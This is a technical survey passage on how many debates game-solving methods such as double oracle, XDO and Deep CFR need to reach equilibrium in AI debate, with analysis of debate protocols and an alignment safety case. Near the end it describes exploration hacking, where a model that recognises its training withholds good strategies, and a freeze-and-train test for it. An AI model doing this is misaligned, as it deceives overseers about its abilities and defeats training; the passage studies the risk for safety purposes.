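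Zhang and Sandholm (2024) note in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that, in practice, tens or hundreds of rounds often produce strong play even in enormous games. But they prove that the number of rounds can be exponential in the size of the game tree.

Their example translates easily into a debate. Chance picks one of k questions, both debaters see it, and they answer yes or no at the same time. On question 1, Alice wins if the answers match. On every other question, she wins unless she says no and Bob says yes. In a simple equilibrium, both debaters flip a coin to answer question 1 and say yes to every other question.

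Write a plan as a string of digits, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For three questions, let Alice start with 111 and Bob with 000. Double oracle can then go as follows:

| Round | Equilibrium of the small game | Alice adds | Bob adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 against 000 | 000 | 001 |
| 2 | 111 against 001 | 001 | 010 |
| 3 | 111 against 010 | 010 | 011 |
| 4 | 111 against 011 | 011 | nothing new |

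In each of these rounds Alice loses on question 1 and wins on the others, and Bob can do no better against 111. Her best response is to copy his current plan, which would win her every question. The copies she collected earlier don't help, because each has her answering no to some question where Bob now answers yes. Bob adds a plan that is no better than his current one, and he plays it in the next equilibrium. He has 2^(k−1) plans in which he answers no to question 1, and double oracle goes through all of them while the exploitability gap stays at 1/k.

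With 21 questions, that takes more than a million rounds. But the formula (XA + YB)/ε² gives only about 52,500 debates for XA + YB = 84 and ε = 0.04, which is just below the gap of 1/21.

The example depends on unlucky starting plans and an unlucky choice every time equilibria or responses are equally good. If the algorithm added a response only when it raised the payoff by some minimum amount, Bob would stop adding useless plans and the proof would fail. Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether a simple change like this guarantees a polynomial number of rounds in game trees.

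Double oracle is slow in another of their games even without unlucky ties. Both players write a k-digit binary number, one digit at a time, without seeing the other's digits. The player with the larger number wins, and wins double if it is larger by exactly one. A best response is never more than one above the largest number collected so far, so from a random start double oracle climbs towards the top one number at a time, which takes on the order of 2^k rounds. But a tree in which players remember their own digits has 2^k − 1 information sets for each player, so this game shows only that the number of rounds can grow in proportion to XA + YB.

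### Mixing at every information set

Much of the trouble comes from mixing whole plans. *XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which Alice first chooses one of two games of rock-paper-scissors. Both players know which game she chose, and they move simultaneously. Alice has six plans, but Bob has nine, because he must prepare a move for each game. In 150 trials with random starting strategies and exact best responses, PSRO collected all six of Alice's plans every time and all nine of Bob's 122 times. With ten games to choose from, Bob would have 59,049 plans but only 30 pairs of information set and move.

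Extensive-form double oracle (XDO) collects moves instead of plans. If one of Bob's strategies plays rock in the first game and paper in the second, and another does the reverse, XDO lets him mix rock and paper separately in each game. The small game is now the part of the tree containing only the moves that some collected strategy makes at each information set. A best response can beat the small game's equilibrium only by making a move that isn't in the small game yet. So each round before the last adds at least one move, and the number of rounds is at most linear in the number of information sets. A debate takes at most XA + YB rounds, so the small tree's limit falls from 1,056 rounds to 30.

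XDO often does much better because one response can add moves at many positions. Suppose a debate is about one of k questions, each with n possible answers, and Alice wins if she and her opponent, answering simultaneously, give the same answer. McAleer and colleagues prove that XDO stops within 2n rounds, however many questions there are. They also show that PSRO needs at least k(n − 1) + 1 rounds for some versions in which different matches have different payoffs. With 1,000 questions and ten possible answers to each, PSRO needs at least 9,001 rounds in those versions, while XDO needs at most 20 when all matches have the same payoff.

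The drawback of XDO is that its small game is harder to solve. If PSRO has collected ten networks for each debater, then at ε = 0.1, about 184,000 debates are enough to estimate the table of 100 pairings and solve it. In the neural version of XDO, each debater can choose a different network at every turn. If each network always says the same thing in the same position, a debate of six statements becomes the running example with ten options per statement, for which the general lower bound is on the order of 110 million debates. McAleer and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in Leduc poker, a small card game, when they gave it 20 copies of every action. Neural XDO still beat PSRO, but by less than in their experiments with tables, because solving the small game used up much of the training.

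### Regret minimisation inside double oracle

When the small game is a large tree, solving it exactly takes a lot of computation, so XDO runs counterfactual regret minimization until the gap within the small game falls below a threshold. In the standard version, the threshold halves every time the tree grows. Halving the error takes four times as many updates, so after J small games the total number of updates contains a factor of 4^J, which is about a trillion at J = 20. Tang, Dinh and colleagues (2023) show in *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* that the total can be exponential in the number of information sets, because J can be as large as that number. Their alternative, periodic double oracle, computes new best responses after a fixed number of updates, whether or not the small game is nearly solved, which keeps the total polynomial.

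*Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces full passes through the small tree with outcome sampling. Let M be the number of information sets in the last small game and A the number of options at each. The paper's best version visits on the order of J·A·H·M²/ε² nodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. A sampled game visits about H nodes, so this is roughly J·A·M²/ε² episodes.

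In the debate with six statements, suppose ten small games are enough and the last one has two options per statement. Then M is 63, and at ε = 0.1 the formula gives about 8 million episodes, compared with 110 million for the full tree. But that count excludes the best responses, which are exact in this version and require a pass through the whole tree. The paper also analyses approximate responses, but it assumes that each one takes only about as much work as a single game.

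Another way to save work is to keep what was learned in earlier rounds. Online double oracle runs a learner similar to Hedge over the collected strategies, but resets them to equal weights whenever a strategy is added. After T updates its gap is of order √(n log n/T), where n is the size of the larger final collection. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) avoids the reset. Because payoffs are linear, the opponent's average strategy is enough to work out how a new strategy would have done over all past rounds, so the algorithm can give it the weight it would have had if it had been included from the start. If two old strategies have weights 2 and 1 and the new one gets weight 3, their probabilities become 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, whereas a reset would give each 1/3.

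This improves the rate to √(n/T), provided that newly added strategies don't immediately receive too much of the weight. Wang and colleagues support that condition with measurements but don't prove it. The rate also applies only to the gap within the collection of strategies and requires exact payoffs. When they used imperfect best responses, keeping the full history did worse than restarting in two of the three main test games, Leduc poker and a small version of the bidding game Goofspiel. A version that gave the history less influence did best in all three.

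### Equilibria that use few options

Researchers often recommend double oracle for games where some equilibrium has small support, meaning it gives positive probability to few options. The collections must contain the whole support before double oracle can find an exact equilibrium, so a large support guarantees many rounds. In symmetric matrix games with random payoffs, for example, the equilibrium uses about half of the options.

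A small support doesn't guarantee few rounds. Tang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of small games that depends on the support, but their only upper bound is the number of information sets in the full game. The game with k questions has an equilibrium that uses two plans per player, and the game of larger numbers has one that uses a single plan.

*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that no rule for weighting the collected strategies can fix this if it uses only the payoffs among those strategies. For any such rule and every N, there is a game with N strategies per player in which the rule either never reaches equilibrium or reaches it only after collecting all N. This can happen even when a single strategy makes up an equilibrium. Another rule would reach equilibrium in the same game within S + 2 rounds,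 where S is the size of the support, but it requires payoffs from outside the collection.

Their practical algorithm gets some of that information by training several candidate responses each round. It estimates how exploitable the collection would be with each candidate added, and keeps the one that makes it least exploitable. On Goofspiel with 13 cards, exploitability after 154 million steps of play was about 0.05, compared with 0.19 for PSRO with the usual equilibrium weights. Both step counts include the training of all responses, so the improvement holds even with the extra candidates counted.

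A good starting collection of strategies might also help a trainer who has to solve many related games. *CAP-DO* (2026) uses a learned model to propose one, but it still guarantees only that the number of strategies added won't exceed the number left out at the start.

### Adding up the debates

Suppose PSRO runs for n rounds, with E debates to train each response and g debates for each entry in the payoff table. With the starting networks included, each side ends up with n + 1 networks, so the total is

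$$2nE+g(n+1)^2.$$

In their version of Leduc poker with copied actions, McAleer and colleagues trained each response for 40,000 to 100,000 episodes and played 3,000 games per table entry. With those settings, the formula gives:

| Rounds | Episodes for best responses | Episodes for the payoff table |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 to 2 million | 0.4 million |
| 50 | 4 to 10 million | 7.8 million |
| 150 | 12 to 30 million | 68 million |

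The number of games needed to fill the payoff table grows with the square of the number of rounds. McAleer and colleagues left these games out of their training totals, which is reasonable when simulating a game takes little compute. In debate, each of these games needs a verdict, and including them would make the total after 150 rounds three to seven times the count for training alone.

The number of games per entry, g, has a proved bound. For 50 rounds, about 2,500 debates per entry keep every estimate within 0.05 of the truth with 98% confidence. The equilibrium computed from the table then has a gap of at most 0.1 within the small game.

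E, the number of debates needed to train a response, has a proved bound only for tabular learners. As in fictitious play, the bound is about XA/ε² for Alice and YB/ε² for Bob. With neural networks, McAleer and colleagues stopped training a response when its average payoff had risen by less than 0.01 since the previous check, 20,000 episodes earlier, but that doesn't show the response was close to the best possible.

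It has been proved that the number of rounds, n, is at most the number of plans for PSRO with exact responses and at most XA + YB for XDO. Both limits are far too high to use for planning. With tabular learners, XDO's limit gives a total on the order of (XA + YB)²/ε² debates, or about 10^14 for six statements with ten options each at ε = 0.1.

Double oracle, like fictitious play, trains a response in every round, and in the worst case each response takes enough debates to learn the equilibrium directly. Double oracle can save debates only if training a response takes far fewer than that, perhaps because the network generalises between positions or starts from the weights of an earlier one.

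## Guarantees for games too large to list

A network that generalises can learn about one position from debates that went through others, whereas a table learns about a position only from debates that reached it. In natural language, the same position would almost never come up twice. If a statement is twenty words long and each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^80 possible statements, so XA is at least 10^80 even if Alice speaks only once. Proofs for such games replace XA + YB with a smaller number, for example the number of features that determine the verdict. To do this, they assume something about the judge or give the learner more than one verdict per debate.

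### Verdicts that depend on a few features

Take a public debate of two statements, in which Alice says a and Bob replies b. Suppose her chance of winning is a weighted sum of d features of the pair:

$$u(a,b)=\theta_1\varphi_1(a,b)+\dots+\theta_d\varphi_d(a,b).$$

The features might measure how much evidence a statement cites or whether it answers the previous statement. The trainer can compute the features for any two texts, so only the d weights θ are unknown.

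The trainer can always choose d pairs such that the features of every other pair are a combination of theirs, with coefficients between −1 and 1. It plays each of the d pairs n times and predicts the verdict for any other pair by combining the average results with that pair's coefficients. Each average has a standard error of at most 0.5/√n, so a prediction has a standard error of at most 0.5√(d/n). About d/ε² plays of each pair reduce the prediction's standard error to ε, for a total of about d²/ε² debates.

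*Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (2021) proves that on the order of d²/ε² samples are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, for games where one player moves first and the other sees the move before replying. It also proves a lower bound of order d/ε². With d = 20 features and ε = 0.1, the first formula gives 40,000 debates, however many statements the language allows.

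A longer public debate is a Markov game whose state is the transcript so far. *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (2020) analyses linear Markov games, where the chance of moving from state s to state s′ is a weighted sum of d features of s and the players' moves, with separate weights for each s′. Debate fits this assumption only if d is as large as the number of transcripts, because each pair of transcript and next statement leads to a different new transcript, which makes the table of transitions an identity matrix. For six statements with ten options each, d would be at least 100,000.

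Linear mixture games avoid this problem because their features also describe the next state, and one set of weights covers all next states. One feature can express the rule that a new statement goes at the end of the transcript. The verdict becomes a final move to an "Alice won" or "Bob won" state, with a probability that depends on the unknown weights. For these games, Chen, Zhou and Gu (2021) prove in *Almost Optimal Algorithms for Two-player Zero-Sum Linear Mixture Markov Games* that the exploitability gaps add up to order dH√T over T moves, the best possible rate apart from logarithms. This means about d²H³/ε² episodes, or 8.6 million for d = 20 features, H = 6 statements and ε = 0.1. The tabular minimum is on the order of 110 million episodes with ten options per statement and 10^26 with 10,000 options.

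### Is there reason to think a judge is linear?

The expected verdict is always linear in the sequence-form weights, and Maiti and colleagues use this to write any extensive-form game as a linear bandit. But their bandit has a coordinate for every node of the tree, so linearity alone doesn't reduce the number of judged games needed. To reduce it, the trainer needs a short list of features that it knows in advance.

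Judge models often compute a score by applying a linear layer to a few thousand internal features, then turn the score into a probability. If a trainer fitted only that last layer to human verdicts, the assumption would be roughly true by construction for the fitted judge, though not for the humans. The guarantee would still require a very large number of debates, since d²H³/ε² is 3.6 × 10^11 with 4,096 features.

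Logical arguments are a harder case. Suppose twenty features record whether each of twenty steps is sound, and the judge accepts the conclusion only if every step it rests on is sound. The verdict is then the product of the features for those steps, which no weighted sum of the twenty features can reproduce. If the trainer doesn't know which steps matter, it needs a feature for each of the roughly one million subsets of steps.

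Small departures from linearity can also add up. If the true verdicts differ from the best linear formula by up to 0.01, a prediction that combines 20 average results can be off by about 0.2, however many debates the trainer runs. *Learning Two-Player Mixture Markov Games* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) replaces the list of features with a kernel, which measures how similar two situations are. The paper also analyses models that fit imperfectly, with neural networks in mind, but the trainer still has to know a suitable kernel.

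### General classes of models

*Posterior Sampling for Competitive RL* (Qiu, Dai and colleagues, 2023) drops the linearity assumption. Its learner starts from a set F of candidate models and assumes that one of them is exactly right. Before each episode, it draws a model at random, favouring models that fit past games and give Alice a high value, and computes her equilibrium policy in that model. It then draws a second model, this time favouring a low value for her, and uses it to compute Bob's best response to her policy. The two policies play the game, and the learner uses the result to update the probabilities of all the models. The same procedure with the roles swapped trains Bob.

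The number of episodes depends on how often a model that fits all the past games can still be wrong about the next one. A common measure of this is the eluder dimension. It is the length of the longest list of situations in which, at every entry, two models that nearly agree on all earlier entries can still disagree. Qiu and colleagues use a relative of it called the generalized eluder coefficient. This is the smallest number d for which the total prediction error over T episodes is at most

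$$\sqrt{d\times(\text{each new model's squared error on all earlier games, summed})}$$

plus smaller terms. If F is finite, about d·H·log|F|/ε² episodes are enough. For linear mixture games, d is of order H³ times the number of features. The logarithm comes from starting with all models equally likely. If the learner's initial beliefs already gave the true model a probability of one in a thousand, 6.9 would replace log|F|, so what a language model knows before training could reduce the count.

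In the lower bound's hard game, one speaker makes six choices, each among ten options, and only one of the million sequences wins more often than the rest. A set F with one model per sequence contains the true model, and log|F| is only 13.8. But because the game lacks structure, evidence about one sequence gives almost no information about the others, and the learner still needs about 10^6/ε² episodes. The coefficient d must therefore be at least of order 10^6/(6 × 13.8), or about 12,000, and a seventh choice would raise that to about 89,000.

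A neural network that could represent any judge would have this problem. To get a guarantee, the trainer would have to show that the verdicts come from a class with a small coefficient, which nobody has shown for verdicts on natural-language arguments. The class of possible judges also matters in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), which counts the mistakes a debate protocol makes when the judge comes from a given class of verifiers.

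The algorithm must also solve each model it draws, and solving a public debate is PSPACE-hard in general, even when the judge is known.

### When part of the state is hidden

A debate's outcome may depend on things neither side can see, such as the judge's current beliefs. In a partially observable Markov game, the players see only observations that depend on a hidden state. Liu, Szepesvári and Jin (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games*, prove that self-play can find an ε-equilibrium in poly(S, A, O, H, 1/α)/ε² episodes, where S is the number of hidden states, A the number of joint moves and O the number of joint observations. Their algorithm keeps all models that fit past games almost as well as the best one, and plays an equilibrium based on the most optimistic values among them. It generally takes more than polynomial computing time.

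The number α measures how much the observations reveal about the hidden state. Suppose the judge leans towards either Alice or Bob, and nods or frowns after each statement. If the judge nods with probability 0.6 when leaning towards Alice and 0.4 when leaning towards Bob, α is 0.2. If the judge shows nothing until the verdict, α is zero and the theorem gives no bound. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) introduced the condition for a single learner and proved that some dependence on 1/α is unavoidable.

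The hard game has a silent judge and only two hidden states: the speaker has either made every choice correctly so far or made a mistake. A small number of hidden states is therefore not enough. Liu and colleagues also cover games in which it takes m consecutive observations to reveal the state, but their bound for those games contains a factor of A^m. With a silent judge, m has to be the length of the whole debate, so A^m is at least the number of complete debates. A judge who reported a leaning after every statement would make α positive, but this would require more judging. Even then, the bound is polynomial in the number of possible statements, so it is too large to be useful when there are 10^80 of them.

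The number of games needed also depends on what the learner can observe. Liu and colleagues prove that a learner who controls only one player, and never sees the other's observations or moves, may need exponentially many games, even when α is 1 and the opponent follows a fixed policy that the learner knows. If the players can see each other's observations and moves after each game, a polynomial number of games is enough to do almost as well as the value of the game. A developer who trains both debaters already has the complete transcripts.

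### Where a network's errors enter the bound

Before neural networks, researchers shrank large games by merging similar information sets. *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* (2014) bounds the resulting regret by adding terms for how much the merged sets differ in their payoffs and chance probabilities. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2018) introduced Deep CFR, which uses a network to determine which information sets are alike.

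In each iteration, Deep CFR samples K traversals of the game for one player using external sampling, which tries every option at that player's turns. It stores the resulting regrets in a memory and trains a network from scratch to predict their average at each information set. Regret matching then turns the predictions into the next strategy, and a second network learns the average strategy.

Let ε_L be the amount by which the first network's mean squared error exceeds the lowest possible error on the same data. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Brown and colleagues prove that a player's average regret eventually falls to at most

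$$4X\sqrt{A\,\varepsilon_L}.$$

The exploitability gap is then at most the sum of this amount for the two players. Only a better network can lower this bound further, not more iterations. The number of information sets X remains in the formula because total regret can be as large as the sum of the local regrets. ε_L is an average, so a network with a small ε_L could still be wrong at the information sets that matter most.

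In the debate of six statements with ten options each, Bob has 101,010 information sets. To guarantee him an average regret of 0.05, the excess error must be below 1.5 × 10^−15. The proof also defines the error at an information set as a distance but later equates it with the squared distance, which is what the training loss measures. Correcting this slip changes the bound to 4X√(A√ε_L) and lowers the limit on the excess error to about 2 × 10^−30.

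Even with a perfect network, the theorem requires on the order of X²A/ε² iterations, more than the best tabular algorithms need. Each traversal of this debate takes 1,000 verdicts. The proof also assumes that the memory can hold every sampled regret. Brown and colleagues tested Deep CFR on a poker game with over a billion information sets, using a network with 98,948 parameters. The theorem is much too weak to explain good play at that scale, so the case for the method rests on experiments.

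*Alternative Function Approximation Parameterizations for Solving Games* (D'Orazio, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) derives similar bounds for other ways of turning predicted regrets into probabilities. The bound for softmax, which language models use, depends less on the number of options. In the paper's experiments, regret matching did better when the approximation error was small, and softmax could do better when it was large.

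### Best responses on demand

Another line of theory assumes that each player has a best-response oracle, as in double oracle, that can pick the best of N options in a single step. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, prove that approximating the value of an N-by-N game with such oracles still takes computing time on the order of √N in the worst case, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the options are statements 1,000 bits long, N is 2^1000 and √N is 2^500.

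*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by adding randomness. Its pure oracle returns the statement with the highest total payoff against everything the opponent has said so far, as in fictitious play. Its smooth oracle first adds a random bonus to each statement's total. Suppose Bob has said H six times and T four times in ten rounds of the H-or-T game. The pure oracle always returns H, so Bob can predict it. With the bonuses recommended for a 100-round run, which average 12, the smooth oracle returns H only 58% of the time.

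With one call to the smooth oracle per round, Alice's expected regret is of order √(T ln N). Chen and colleagues call this external regret, and it is the kind that leads to equilibrium in zero-sum games. For N = 2^1000, ln N is about 693, so ln N/ε² is about 69,000 rounds at ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

Their main algorithm also limits internal regret, which is what a player would have gained by replacing one particular statement with another every time it came up. Low internal regret matters mainly in games that are not zero-sum, where it leads to a correlated equilibrium. The algorithm works with N² + N modifications of Alice's strategy, such as "always say k" and "say k whenever you would have said i". Each round has four steps:

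1. Draw about T log(T/δ) sets of random bonuses, where δ is the allowed chance of failure, and ask the oracle for the best modification under each.
2. Average the modifications it returns.
3. Find a mixed strategy that this average leaves unchanged.
4. Play that strategy and observe the payoffs.

The average modification leaves Alice's strategy unchanged, so the most she can gain by a fixed modification is the amount by which the sequence of averages falls short of the best modification in hindsight. The third step is quick because only the statements that appear in the sampled modifications matter. Both kinds of regret are of order √(T ln N), even against an opponent that adapts, and each round takes time polynomial in T to compute.

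### What the oracle would cost in debate

Each of the 69,000 rounds uses more than one verdict, because Alice learns afterward how every possible statement would have done against Bob's strategy, and the oracle searches all N statements. If the verdicts on different statements are unrelated, finding a nearly best response is the bandit problem again and takes about N/ε² debates. In that case, the oracle itself needs exponentially many debates. A language model trained to respond to Bob could replace the oracle, but no theorem gives the number of verdicts that training takes.

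The bonuses are another obstacle because each of the 2^1000 possible strings needs its own. With the settings recommended for 69,000 rounds, the average bonus is 10, but the largest is about 6,900. A good argument gains at most one point per round, so for roughly the first 6,900 rounds the oracle would return a random string that happened to have a huge bonus.

The logarithm is also small only if each debater speaks once, without hearing the other. When Bob hears Alice first, each of his options in the table is a plan with a reply to everything she might say. If Alice has 10^80 possible openings, ln N is more than 10^80.

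Chen and colleagues tried the idea on 100 questions from the easy part of QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge, and only the debaters could read the passage. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one, for up to five rounds. After each round, the judge gave its probability for each answer. In one version, each debater saw these probabilities with random noise of standard deviation 0.2 added. In another, the debaters sampled their text at a temperature of 0.8 instead of always choosing the most likely word. A third version combined the two changes.

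All three versions produced more correct verdicts than the control without noise, but only the combined version's improvement was significant. Its p-value was 0.045 on a one-tailed test, which is weak evidence when three versions were compared. The experiment suggests that some randomness may help debaters, but it doesn't test the regret bound, because the debaters did not learn from one debate to the next and the noise was added to one displayed probability instead of as a separate bonus for every statement.

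### A small set of sensible statements

Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, assume that only r of the N statements are worth making, and that Alice doesn't know which. Each of these r statements gives her a payoff of at least 1 whatever Bob says, while every other statement gives her at most ρ < 1. Their algorithm starts with one arbitrary statement and repeatedly adds best responses, which are always among the r good statements. An ordinary learning algorithm runs on the statements collected so far and restarts whenever the collection grows.

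The result is a bound of order √(T r³ log r) on swap regret, a stronger form of internal regret that lets the player replace every statement at once. The bound does not depend on N, but the algorithm still needs the smooth oracle to keep external regret low as well. Buzaglo and colleagues report no experiments.

They give debate as an example, but the assumption can't hold for both sides of a zero-sum game. By definition, Alice and Bob would each get a higher payoff when both make good statements than when both talk nonsense, which is impossible because their payoffs have a constant sum. The argument about best responses needs only a weaker condition, that a good statement does better than a bad one against the same reply. This condition can hold for both debaters, but it would fail if the judge sometimes fell for nonsense.

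A second problem is that the algorithm adds statements only during the first log T rounds, about 20 out of a million. If Bob changes his arguments later, Alice may need a statement she never collected, and her swap regret can then grow in proportion to T. The proof seems to work if she keeps looking for new best responses throughout training.

External regret is enough for debate. At ε = 0.1, the external-regret bound gives about 69,000 rounds for statements of 1,000 bits. At the same ε, r³ log r/ε², where r is the number of sensible statements, is about 7 × 10^11 even when r is only 1,000.

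## Learning results proved for debate protocols

So far ε has been a free choice, usually 0.1. In a debate, the protocol determines how small ε has to be, because the trainer needs true claims to win more often than false ones.

### How close to equilibrium is close enough

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) describe a debate protocol using two probabilities, c and s. Alice defends a claim and Bob disputes it. If the claim is true, an honest Alice wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. If the claim is false, an honest Bob limits Alice's probability of winning to at most s. In an appendix, they treat each claim as a zero-sum game in which Alice's payoff is her probability of winning.

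Suppose that neither debater could gain more than ε by changing strategy. If the claim is true, honest play would give Alice at least c, so she must already be winning with probability at least c − ε. If the claim is false, the same argument for Bob shows that she wins with probability at most s + ε. These two ranges don't overlap as long as

$$\varepsilon<\frac{c-s}{2}.$$

An exploitability gap below (c − s)/2 is therefore enough. The argument compares each debater's play only with honest play, so it still holds if some other strategy, too complex for any real system, would gain more.

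When human judgments are consistent, c is 1 and s is 0, so ε only has to be below 0.5. When they vary at random, the protocol in the paper has c = 3/5 and s = 2/5, so ε has to be below 0.1. For six statements with ten options each, (XA + YB)/ε² is 110 million debates at ε = 0.1, but Alice could then win half the time whether her claim is true or false, so a trainer would want a smaller ε. At ε = 0.05, the formula gives 440 million debates, after which Alice wins at least 55% of the time with a true claim and at most 45% with a false one. Telling these rates apart with 99% confidence takes about 920 further debates on each claim.

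Repeating each debate 41 times and taking the majority result would raise c to about 0.9 and the tolerance to 0.4. This would divide 1/ε² by 16, but each episode would take 41 debates instead of one.

If the trainer knows only the average gap over many claims, that average must be much smaller than the gap allowed on a single claim. An average of 0.001 guarantees that at most 1% of claims have a gap of 0.1 or more. Lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies 1/ε² by 10,000.

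### What doubly-efficient debate makes efficient

In the simplest of these protocols, Alice writes out every step of a long computation, Bob points to a step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Honest play takes little more computing time than the computation itself, and the judge consults a human only a constant number of times.

The game is large despite this efficiency. If the computation has 20 steps and each writes one bit, Alice has about a million possible transcripts and Bob has 20 replies to each, so XA + YB is about 22 million. The theorem shows that an efficient honest strategy exists, but it does not bound how many debates a learner needs to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that training needs only a bounded number of human judgments, but their bound is for one debate.

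Even one debate can require many human judgments when those judgments vary. In the protocol for this case, Alice states the probability of each step's outcome, and Bob can stop the debate to challenge one of them. The judge then estimates that probability from repeated human answers. The number of answers needed depends on K, which measures how much the final result changes when human judgments change slightly. With K = 1, the constants in the proof require about 20 million answers to settle one challenge. Smaller constants might be possible, but the number of human judgments can still be far larger than the number of episodes.

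### Prover-estimator debate

Writing out every step is impractical for long arguments. Recursive debate avoids this by splitting a claim into subclaims and following only one of them, but this allows arguments whose flaw neither side can find. Suppose Alice says that a huge number is prime because each of several ranges contains no factor of it. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number is not prime, but Bob can't say which range contains a factor.

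*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives Bob an easier job. He assigns a probability to each subclaim, and Alice picks one and says whether his probability is too high or too low. If one of q subclaims is false and nobody knows which, Bob can give each a probability of 1 − 1/q, and Alice has almost nothing to gain. Honest arguments must also be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims barely change the probability of the main claim. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects the error.

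The theorem uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds to it. Let σ be the size of the errors that a stable argument tolerates and n the length of the question in bits. If both debaters are within α of optimal in this sense, with

$$\alpha<\frac{\sigma}{2n},$$

then Alice answers more than a share 1 − 4σ of questions correctly. The proof compares her play with honest play and Bob's with a good estimator, so a pair of strategies with an exploitability gap below α would also do.

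The tolerance is so small because the rewards start small and grow steeply. An honest Alice may lose points for several rounds before Bob's errors show, so each round's reward must be much larger than the last, 800 times as large when σ = 0.01. The first reward, for a correct initial answer, is only 1/n. In a debate that breaks the claim down once, the theorem's settings give n = 800² = 640,000, which is a document of about 80,000 characters. Then α must be below 7.8 × 10^−9. Payoffs here run from −1 to 1, and after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1, 1/ε² is about 6.6 × 10^16. Even for the small tree with sixteen verdicts, where XA + YB is 30, the worst-case formula gives 2 × 10^18 debates.

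Actual rewards might vary much less than the formula assumes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect a useful training signal after about n debates, far fewer than a simpler recursive debate would need, but that estimate covers only the start of learning. With these values of σ and n, the theorem also allows unstable arguments on at most one question in 256 million.

The proof constructs Bob's probabilities by online gradient descent, a standard low-regret learning method, but every step compares them with the correct answers, which nobody has. The number of steps limits the size of the program that plays Bob's strategy, not the number of verdicts needed to learn it. That size grows like 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims. With σ = 0.01, q is at least in the hundreds, ignoring constants.

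For training, they recommend several updates to Bob for every update to Alice, so she always faces something close to a best response. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried this with a language model of about one billion parameters, on questions about long passages. They updated Bob in every iteration and Alice in every fifth, and the debaters settled into degenerate strategies. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives at equilibrium and what gradient training can learn. They may be right, but their runs lasted at most 100 iterations, so Alice received no more than 20 updates. They also trained Bob directly on the accuracy of his probabilities instead of on the game's rewards. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether longer training on the game itself would reach an equilibrium.

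### A safety case that assumes equilibrium

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline a safety case, a structured argument that an AI agent is safe to use for research inside an AI company. Their first claim is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game. The second is that the agent makes few mistakes at any such equilibrium, and two more cover its behaviour in use. They say that current techniques can't yet support a strong version of this argument. For prover-estimator debate, "approximate" would have to mean within σ/(2n).

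UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also published the sketch as a lightly edited post, which divides the first claim into three parts:

- An efficient pair of models at an approximate equilibrium exists, which a proof would have to show.
- Training has reached a local equilibrium. The evidence would be that further training brings little improvement and the outputs look reasonable.
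- This local equilibrium is also an approximate global one.

Flat rewards are poor evidence of equilibrium, because a strategy can win its usual share and still be easy to exploit, as in the H-or-T game. For the third part, UK AISI notes that a computer can solve tabular Stackelberg games in time proportional to their size, but that debate isn't tabular. Even if it were, proportional time would be little help with 10^80 possible statements. UK AISI also warns in the post that debate may have "bad constants or exponents".

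UK AISI worries most about exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying a good strategy so that training won't reinforce it. The regret guarantees for game trees assume this doesn't happen, because they require the learner to follow a rule that sets the probability of every move. A language model that can recognise its own training might not follow the rule. The institute has no reliable way to exclude this yet, but suggests some tests. In one, the trainer freezes Alice and keeps training Bob. If Alice's reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back. The test measures how much Bob could gain by switching strategies, which is one half of the exploitability gap. It gives only a lower limit on that gain, since Bob may also fail to find the strategy that beats Alice.

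### Learning what an unknown judge accepts

The guarantees for honest play in these protocols take the judge's rule as given. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak, Sabato and Urner study how to learn that rule, and they count wrong answers instead of measuring distance from equilibrium.

In each round, Alice receives a question, answers yes or no, and argues for her answer while Bob argues against it. The judge applies a fixed rule to the transcript and announces which answer wins. The debaters know only that the rule belongs to a given class of rules. Under each rule in the class, the correct answer to a question is the one that Alice can defend against any reply. The debaters hear the verdicts but never the correct answers. A round counts as a mistake if Alice's answer is wrong, even if she wins.

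Neither the tree algorithms nor Chen and colleagues' debaters have to identify a rule, because the algorithms allow any payoff for any transcript and the debaters rely on an oracle. When a rule does have to be identified, the class of possible rules can make learning much easier, because one verdict may answer many questions.

Lechner and colleagues first let the two debaters cooperate as a single learner. Imagine a tree of everything that could happen. At each node a question arrives, and each branch is one answer together with one complete debate, followed by a verdict. Every path has to agree with at least one rule in the class. For a path q and a set of correct answers h that its verdicts still allow, let m(h, q) be the number of wrong answers along q if h is the truth. The debate learning dimension is

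$$\sup_{\text{trees}}\ \min_{q}\ \max_{h}\ m(h,q).$$

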